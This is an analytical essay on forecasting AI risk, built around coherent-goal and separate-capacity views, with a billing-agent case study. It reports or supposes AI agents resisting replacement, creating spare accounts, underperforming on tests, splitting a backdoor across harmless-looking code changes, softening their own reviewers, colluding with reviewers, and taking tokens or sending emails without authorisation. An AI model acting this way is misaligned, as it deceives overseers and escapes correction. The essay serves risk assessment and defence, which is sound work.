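The coherent-optimiser picture is also useful here, because a strongly goal-directed system may be able to work around an ability it lacks. If it can't deceive the staff, it could look for an attack that doesn't involve them. The forecaster's list of four abilities was based on their own plan for the robbery, and the AI might find a plan that needs only three. For most abilities, though, the capacities picture better forecasts when they will arrive, because it identifies what is still missing and so what to monitor.

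### How often systems cause accidents

The number of accidents depends on how much people use AI as well as on how reliable it is:

expected accidents = number of uses × chance of a serious error per use × chance that nothing catches it

If AI systems are used a million times a day, make a serious error in one use in 100,000, and have safeguards that miss one error in ten, we should expect one accident a day. If the systems became ten times as reliable while use grew thirtyfold, we should expect three a day, although a forecast based only on the models' reliability would predict fewer accidents.

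In their original blog post, Hägele and colleagues gave an example of the kind of accident they expected, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their experiments measured error-incoherence, the share of error that varies between runs. This measure doesn't provide any of the three numbers.

An average error rate can also be misleading, because error rates depend so much on the task. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs of AISI's hacking test, whereas such behaviour seems to be extremely rare in everyday use. If a company's agents perform a million routine tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, and 100 security tests, each with a 20% chance, the company should expect one serious error from the routine work and twenty from the tests. The capacities picture suits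 this kind of forecast because with it the forecaster considers which tools and permissions each system has, and what work people give it.

The coherent-optimiser picture does better when the scoring is flawed. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it circled indefinitely, collecting points, instead of trying to win the race. A forecaster who asked what would earn the most points might have predicted this. They would also have known that better steering wouldn't fix the problem, since a more skilful system would circle more efficiently. Failures like this don't cancel out over many runs, and they can become more common as systems improve.

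### Correction in unfamiliar situations

Past behaviour is less helpful when the new situation differs from the tests in ways that matter. Consider an agent that manages deliveries for a chain of warehouses. It stopped whenever testers told it to, but no test lasted more than a day. After eight months, the company tells it to hand over to a replacement with different priorities. The agent now has plans in progress and months of notes about how to carry them out. If it has any aim beyond the current day's deliveries, it has far more to lose than it did in the tests.

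A forecaster using the coherent-optimiser picture can identify this as a dangerous moment without any examples of it. An agent with a lasting aim has reason to avoid a replacement that would abandon that aim, and the reason gets stronger as more of its plans depend on staying in charge. A forecaster using the capacities picture would check whether anything in the system could preserve an aim for eight months, such as a standing instruction or the notes. If nothing could, the eight months would give the agent no new reason to resist.

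Behaviour in training may fit several explanations that we can tell apart only later. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues in which an AI learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to collect shields, which protected it. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although it no longer needed them.

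A warehouse agent might send out delivery plans from habit or in pursuit of a goal. If it is only a habit, the agent may carry on for a few minutes after its dismissal, and revoking its password will end the problem. An agent with a goal might have prepared for dismissal by creating a second account.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model would resist correction in each of 200 untested situations. If resistance depends on the details of each situation, and the situations are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, but the model will accept correction in most of them. If resistance depends on a single trait that the model either has or lacks, there is only a 1% chance that it happens at all, but then it happens in all 200. The capacities picture tends to predict isolated failures, and the coherent-optimiser picture a small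 chance of a general one. The expected number of failures is two in both cases, so that number can't distinguish the two pictures.

Some philosophers doubt that a very capable AI would keep a dangerous goal for long. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if its general intelligence were rich enough to include reflecting on its own goals. Such an AI would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any such change. Reflection could also strengthen a bad goal. As Grace suggested, reflection may settle a conflict between motives, and the motive that remains could be the worse one.

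For this forecast, the coherent-optimiser picture is the better guide to which situations deserve attention. It gives no probability that the warehouse agent will resist, because that depends on whether training gave the agent a lasting aim.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Whether AI could take power from people depends on both its abilities and its motives. In his 2021 report, which covers the period up to 2070, Carlsmith divided the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

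| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
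| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate, and Bales and colleagues cite it as more than 10%.

Multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. In the bank robbery example, if the four abilities always arrive together, the chance of getting all four is 50% × 100% × 100% × 100%, or 50%. It would be a mistake to keep using 50% for the later abilities after assuming that the first had arrived.

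Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who break an event into stages don't revise their estimates for later stages enough, avoid probabilities close to 100%, and overlook routes to the same outcome that skip a stage. In August 2015, for example, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate strong enough to survive the first four would have found the last two easier.

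Trump's victory doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Refusing to multiply probabilities is also risky, because a detailed story can seem more probable than it is if nobody counts how many things have to go right. The sensible response is to imagine that each stage has happened, ask what else would then probably be true, and add up the other routes to the outcome separately.

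Much of the disagreement between the two pictures over Carlsmith's final number is about how closely his third, fourth and fifth steps are connected. On the coherent-optimiser picture, these steps have a common cause. If training reliably produces AI with far-reaching goals, the systems that seek some power will tend to seek as much as they can get. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's first three numbers might then give the fourth step 90% and the fifth 70%, which raises the total from 5% to 12%. On the capacities picture, an AI that seizes extra computers to finish a job may well have no use for them afterwards, so a trillion dollars of damage needn't lead to anything worse.

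### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, helps show where a forecast relies on a unified goal. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each of which speeds up research on the next. Much like real coding agents, the early systems are useful and sometimes dishonest, and they have no plan of their own.

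The scenario assumes much more unity in a later system called Agent-4. Training has made Agent-4 like succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats most rules as annoying constraints. Hundreds of thousands of copies act as a single group with shared interests. They design their successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's rules. In the worse of the two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor that serves both their aims, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

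Each of these is a separate assumption. Experiments on training support the idea that traits spread from one area to another, but copies that share a character may still not share a plan. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model disabled one another's accounts when their instructions conflicted. Agent-4's copies would need a common aim that mattered more to them than their individual instructions. To pass that aim on to Agent-5, they would also have to solve the same alignment problem that OpenBrain failed to solve.

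Kokotajlo and colleagues address some of this. In the better ending, OpenBrain cuts the copies off from their shared memory, which makes it harder for them to coordinate and easier for people to catch them. A supplement to the scenario also considers AI whose goals are a compromise or change with the situation. But the main story depends on the unified version, because a group with shifting goals would struggle to sustain a secret plan through a change of model.

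Recent evidence mostly concerns the scenario's first half. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. The forecast relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and on METR's guess that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. In Naam's comparison, by contrast, the scenario overstated the horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google by more than a hundred times.

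METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, it measures how useful AI is in research and gives little evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would have a plan of its own. If the first half of the forecast comes true, that will support its dates more than its claims about motives.

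### Losing power to a hot mess

An AI doesn't need to be coherent to displace people. One commenter on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable. The commenter also imagines a young civilisation of orcas, which would be far safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm's few activities are more coherent than a human's.

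The commenter distinguishes relative coherence from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, and absolute coherence is how much the system can organise towards a task. Humans have plenty of absolute coherence. People who build a road over an anthill destroy the nest even if they disagree about the route, go over budget and lose interest in the project.

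The analogy of builders and an anthill is a good reply to the claim that messy AI must be harmless. It is less convincing as a complete argument for catastrophe, because the harm depends on the builders wanting something that conflicts with the anthill, and people, unlike the ants, can help write the instructions. A messy AI with mostly decent motives might leave people alone, or help them.

People could also lose power without any AI trying to take it. Bales and colleagues say AI systems might gain power by being extremely capable, by being extremely numerous, or because people hand it over. For example, a city might let one AI draft its budget, another assess benefit claims and a third schedule the police. Even if each did its job better than the officials had, twenty years later there might be nobody at the city council who understood the budget well enough to change it. An investigator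 would find no shared goal, and each system might pass every test for hidden motives.

A forecaster using the coherent-optimiser picture would miss this, because they would be looking for an agent that seeks power. The picture is more useful for forecasting a sudden seizure of power against determined opposition. Such a seizure would require many steps over weeks or months, and people would block some of them. Systems that each followed their own narrow instructions would be unlikely to sustain the effort. Having many such systems wouldn't be enough, as shown by the teams of agents that left most of their computing budget unused.

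### Conditions for the coherent-optimiser picture

Three conditions seem to matter most in deciding whether to treat a system as a single optimiser in a forecast. They are inferences from the evidence on training, testing and teams of agents, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Its aim persists. The system works towards the same result when the prompt, the task and the grader change.
2. Something carries the aim and the progress made so far from one step to the next. This could be the model's own memory, a file of notes or a standing instruction in the scaffolding.
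3. It meets obstacles with new routes. If someone blocks one way to the result, it finds another, including ways that it never practised in training.

A driverless taxi meets the third condition during a journey but fails the first, because the next passenger changes its destination. A chatbot that always favours one airline may meet the first, but if it remembers nothing between conversations, it can't build on what it did in earlier ones. The old "Acme first" note shows that a system can meet all three conditions even when the model inside it doesn't, so the conditions apply to the model together with its memory and tools.

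The three conditions also apply to a particular stretch of time. A coding agent might meet all of them during a six-hour job and none the day after. The coherent-optimiser picture would then be useful for predicting how the agent will respond to a failed test during the job, but not whether it will be hoarding computers next month.

To forecast power-seeking, we would also need to assume that the aim is large enough for more power to keep helping, and that the system has a realistic way to get that power. The forecast then rests mostly on instrumental convergence, and the forecaster can largely ignore how the system works inside.

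If one condition is missing, the capacities picture will usually give a better forecast, but that forecast should account for how soon someone might supply the missing condition. An engineer could give an agent permanent memory in an afternoon, and the next round of training might accidentally give it a lasting aim. The three conditions are probably not independent, since a developer who trains agents for months-long projects has reason to strengthen all of them. A forecaster who gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get 12.5% would repeat the mistake from the bank robbery example.

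## Which picture suits which safety decision?

Developers have to decide which models to release, and companies have to decide what an agent may do, long before anyone can know whether these forecasts are right. They already use both pictures to make these decisions, often in the same document. Capability tests treat dangerous skills as separate capacities, while alignment assessments look for signs that a model consistently pursues a dangerous goal.

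### Ability and propensity

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions once a model becomes capable enough in a dangerous field such as hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold applies whatever the model's goals are, and even if nobody has given it those tools yet. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing when it found that the model might reach this level.

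A release decision can also depend on a model's propensities. Suppose a company's next model is no better at hacking than the last one, but in alignment tests it deceives users and goes beyond its authorised tasks more often. The company might reasonably hold it back because of these problems, which a test of hacking ability would not have revealed.

A bad propensity doesn't prove that a model has a single bad goal, though. A model might deceive users to protect a long-term plan, or because hiding its failures earned reward in training. The company could withhold the model without knowing the cause, but it would need to find out before deciding how to retrain it.

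### What Anthropic's risk reports look for

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage, in which an AI uses its access to an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model did not have "consistent, coherent dangerous goals". It combined this with two claims about ability, that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and that it couldn't reliably cover its tracks.

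Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, looks for "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A model with such goals would pursue them flexibly in very different situations and try to hide them. "Coherent" here is closest to the sense of sustained effort, although the effort is spread over many separate tasks. Anthropic contrasts such goals with context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal in a few situations but does nothing to advance or hide it in others. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) uses the same wording.

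An outside review by METR (2026) lists the report's four general claims: Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce such goals, its tests found no sign of them, Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them, and the model has limited ability to reason in secret and carry out complex long-term plans.

The claim about training relies partly on experience with earlier Claude models, which had similar training and did a great deal of important work without showing such goals. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to rate every training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power or pursue aims in the wider world. Apart from a few environments where the rating failed, none scored above 18. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of a narrow environment, and the experiments on emergent misalignment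 showed that narrow training can have broad effects.

Deliberate attempts to create misaligned models provide better evidence. One model that had learned to cheat behaved badly in some settings but not in others. Models that Anthropic had trained to lie usually admitted it when pressed, and a model with a hidden objective stopped confessing only after intensive extra training. However, these models were less capable than Opus 4.6.

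In tests and internal use, Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and it aggressively collected authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Anthropic thinks the goal of completing assigned tasks explains this behaviour, without any hidden aim. Similarly, investigators later found that Mythos 5's attack on a real software project served its assigned task. A model can therefore act dangerously without a hidden aim, so ruling one out covers only part of the danger. Anthropic also considers its case against context-dependent misalignment weaker, because it can't test every situation.

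The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's next company-wide report, in August 2026, raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to Anthropic's distinction between pervasive misalignment, which should show up in testing, and context-dependent misalignment, which might not. The context could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case a schemer would count as context-dependent even though its goal never changed.

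### Unable, or able but not disposed

These reports combine two forms of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One form, the inability case, lists what a system would have to do to cause some harm and shows that it can't do at least one of those things. It relies on the capacities picture, in which one missing capacity can be enough to prevent the harm.

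A disposition case is an argument that a system won't cause a harm even though it could. If the argument depends on whether the system has a dangerous goal, it relies on the coherent-optimiser picture. It also assumes that the system's good behaviour is somewhat unified, because the system's motives in deployment have to be much the same as those it shows in tests.

The SHADE-Arena test illustrates how much an inability case can establish. Testers tell a model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Suppose each sabotage attempt has an 18% chance of success and the monitor catches every failure. The chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 28 million, so the monitor would almost certainly catch a model that kept trying. But the first attempt still has an 18% chance of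 success, and one success is enough for some kinds of harm. Anthropic's pilot report similarly offers strong reassurance about long, secret plans and less about one-off actions.

A safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm fails if something supplies what the model lacks. This happened in hacking tests where a configuration mistake gave Claude models access to the internet and they broke into real systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models already had the skill to break in, and only the lack of a connection had kept the tests harmless. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three such incidents but missed a fourth.

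An agent can also get a capacity it lacks from another model. If it can't write the code for an attack, it might send the problem to a model that can, perhaps in pieces that look harmless. Testers can also underestimate what a model can do alone. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice. The company had little confidence in the result and thought the model had performed clearly below its real ability.

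A safety case based on a model's disposition can fail because the model is less unified than the case assumes. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulated hacking tests, AISI found that Astra attacked external software projects more often than Sol did. Both results can be right, because good behaviour in everyday coding may not carry over to hacking.

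It can also fail because a model is unified around the wrong goal, recognises the tests and behaves well until they are over. The model's written reasoning might reveal this, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

Each form of safety case therefore depends on the other. Ability tests mislead if a model fails them on purpose, and disposition tests mislead if it can fake good behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal. A clean result reduces that chance to about 0.5% if the tests would expose nine out of ten such models, but only to about 4.5% if they would expose one in ten. This is why much of Anthropic's argument concerns whether its models can hide things. According to thezvi, the August report accepts that many of its other claims would fail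 if the models could hide things.

The pilot report gave reasons to think that Opus 4 wasn't hiding its abilities. Heavy training for reliability would have made it hard to keep underperforming, and seeming unreliable would have led Anthropic to trust it with less. Its weaknesses also fitted a gradual trend from one model to the next. These arguments are good when applied to a model that often failed at tasks lasting less than an hour, but they become weaker as models become more reliable.

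### Three ways that risk rises

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt separates three reasons why the danger grows with ability:

1. More capable AIs are more likely to work against their developers without anyone noticing, partly because they can do more reasoning that they don't write down.
2. People use them for more important work, give them more access and check them less.
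3. If they do try to gain power or cause harm, they are more likely to succeed.

Better alignment may not be enough to reduce the overall risk. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to have a dangerous aim, but gets three times as many opportunities to act on one and is twice as likely to succeed each time. The risk is then roughly ½ × 3 × 2, or three times what it was. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but judged the overall risk higher than before, because the model was more capable and people used it more autonomously.

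Greenblatt also makes rough guesses about the danger if a company made no special effort to control it. AIs that made AI research three times as fast would pose a danger about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for AIs that made it ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs that could just about automate the research completely. These numbers are very uncertain, but a twentyfold increase between the first two stages would only require each of the three factors to become about 2.7 times as large.

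The capacities picture is the better guide to the second and third factors, which developers can partly measure by listing an AI's permissions and testing its skills. Assessing the first factor requires some view about the AI's goals. Greenblatt expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before AIs have enough ability and access to make the overall risk large, although he is less sure of this if models continue to reason in text that people can read.

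### The EU's code of practice

European law doesn't require a choice between the pictures. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

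To identify other serious risks, companies have to consider where danger might come from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows that the code divides these sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances (means of action). In the code's examples listed by the law firm BCLP, the ability to evade human oversight is a capability, while misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and lawlessness are propensities.

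Assessing a model's propensities is broader than looking for coherent dangerous goals. A model that lies to protect a secret plan and one that makes a dangerous mistake once in fifty attempts both have propensities the company should consider. By contrast, thezvi points out that the misalignment scenario in Anthropic's August report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

The code also addresses the main weakness of inability cases, which is that tests can miss abilities the model has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that testers have to bring out as much of a model's ability as the best current methods allow, and guard against deception by the model. Their methods might include extra computing time, tools, scaffolding and further training. Testers must also match the resources of people who might misuse the model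 and the way the company expects customers to use it. A company that tested only the bare model would have a poor basis for claiming that a customer's agent couldn't do something.

### A coding agent with a long memory

Suppose a payments company wants an agent to maintain its billing software. The agent reads bug reports, edits and tests the code, and deploys the changes. It also keeps a file of notes, which it reads before every job. It did well in a two-week trial that began with an empty file, and the managers now have to decide whether to leave it in charge.

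The trial wasn't enough on either picture. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has long-term goals, repeated interactions or tools. The agent could also pick up a dangerous aim after the trial and pass it to later runs through its notes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a real case of a trait spreading during use. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, and other copies picked this up through the internet. Most companies' risk reports don't discuss this kind of spread. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview does, but its reassurance depends on the model being bad at secret long-term planning.

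The two pictures suggest different precautions for the billing agent. The precautions in the table are inferred from the pictures, not from a trial.

| | Capacities picture | Coherent-optimiser picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Give the agent more tools, months of notes and a stronger model to consult, and see what damage it could do. Count its errors on each kind of job. | Look for the same unexplained aim in unrelated jobs. Block that aim in several ways. Tell the agent that a replacement is coming. |
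| Permissions | Let it write changes but not release them. Give it a new password for each job. Delete notes it no longer needs. | Keep the logs, backups and off switch out of its reach. Don't let it edit instructions for itself, its reviewers or its successor. |
| Warning signs | It gains new tools or passwords, staff have to reverse more of its changes, or old notes turn into standing orders. | It creates spare accounts, leaves gaps in the logs, behaves better when watched, or leaves notes on how to avoid review. |

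Many safeguards make sense under both pictures, including testing the agent with a full set of notes, keeping records that it can't change, and having a quick way to restore the old code. Requiring a person to approve every change to the code that moves money can stop a careless deletion as well as a deliberate back door.

The two pictures differ more on what to do after an incident. Suppose the agent finds another team's authentication token and uses it to finish a repair. On the capacities picture, the company should revoke the token, find out why the agent could read it, and perhaps have the agent back at work that afternoon. On the coherent-optimiser picture, it should stop the agent and examine everything it has done since the trial. The agent's later behaviour helps to decide between these responses. If it mentioned the token in its report, it was probably just too eager to finish.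 If it copied the token into its notes, left this out of the report and used the token again in an unrelated job, the company has good reason to do the full investigation.

The pictures also call for different checks. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 changes a year and an engineer inspects 100 of them at random. If 200 changes contain careless errors, the engineer is practically certain to find some. If one contains a back door, the engineer has only a 5% chance of inspecting it. But if 150 changes affect payments or passwords, the engineer could inspect all of those instead and would see any back door in them, though they might not recognise it.

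The company could ask another AI to review the rest. In an account published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that in his experience AI reviewers often miss cheating unless told what kind to look for. Agents that start their own reviewers also sometimes instruct them in ways that lead to a softer review, so the company should write those instructions itself. He also found that work from runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer despite achieving less.

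On the capacities picture, the company might miss a plan whose steps are each harmless on their own. One change could add a setting that skips a security check during testing, a second could move that setting to a file that outsiders can edit, and a third could remove the warning that appears when the setting is on. A reviewer who saw only one of the changes might approve it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe AI agents secretly changing code in high-stakes simulations.

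If the company models its agent as a coherent optimiser, it might miss an agent that reports moving every customer to a new tax rate when it has moved only most of them. Such an agent could pass every test for hidden aims and still send out thousands of wrong bills.

A sensible decision would be to let the agent write any change but release only those that are easy to reverse, and to review this permission regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* supports this approach. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely internally, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The institute therefore recommends releasing AI in stages, monitoring it live and renewing its authorisation repeatedly. For the billing agent, a good time for another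 review would be when it gets a new tool or a large addition to its notes.

### Planning for a coherent adversary

Some precautions make sense only if the agent might be working against the company. One argument for taking them even if this seems unlikely is that the worst errors may be impossible to undo. Another is that an adversary would try to pass the tests, so clean results are weaker evidence against an adversary than against ordinary faults. Security engineers reason similarly when they design a bank vault to resist a skilled burglar, although most passers-by have no interest in robbing the bank.

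The strength of this argument depends on how much the precautions achieve. Suppose the payments company can afford only one of two projects. A search for back doors would halve a 0.2% yearly chance of a $100 million theft, saving $100,000 a year on average. Better testing would cut ordinary failures, which cost $50,000 each, from 20 a year to 10, saving $500,000 a year, so the company should choose testing. If the possible theft were $1 billion, the search would save $1 million a year on average and become the better choice. A loss that would bankrupt the company should get still more weight, because the company couldn't make up for it with savings in later years.

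A small chance of a huge loss doesn't justify every precaution against it. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that picturing AI as a creature with its own drives leads people to put safety effort in the wrong places. The failures at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face partly support him. thezvi describes most of the damage, including accidental corruption of the training process, as incidental rather than intended by the agents. A safety team that only looked for deliberate sabotage could easily have missed this damage.

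A search for an adversary could also miss harm that agents cause as a group. If the company later split the billing work among nine agents, the search might clear all nine while nobody checked the finished program, as happened in the experiments with teams.

Reasoning from worst cases can also keep people from using AI systems as safeguards. Drexler objects to the assumption that all highly capable AIs will inevitably coordinate and rebel, because people who accept it tend to reject using AI to manage other AI. A company that assumed this would have to do without AI reviewers, and its engineers couldn't read all 2,000 changes themselves. It would do better to measure how far it can trust the reviewers, for example by hiding 20 known back doors among the agent's changes and counting how many they report. If they report 18, they are clearly useful, but the company still shouldn't let them approve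 changes to the payment code on their own, because a reviewer that was secretly helping the agent might report every fault it recognised as planted and let a real one through.
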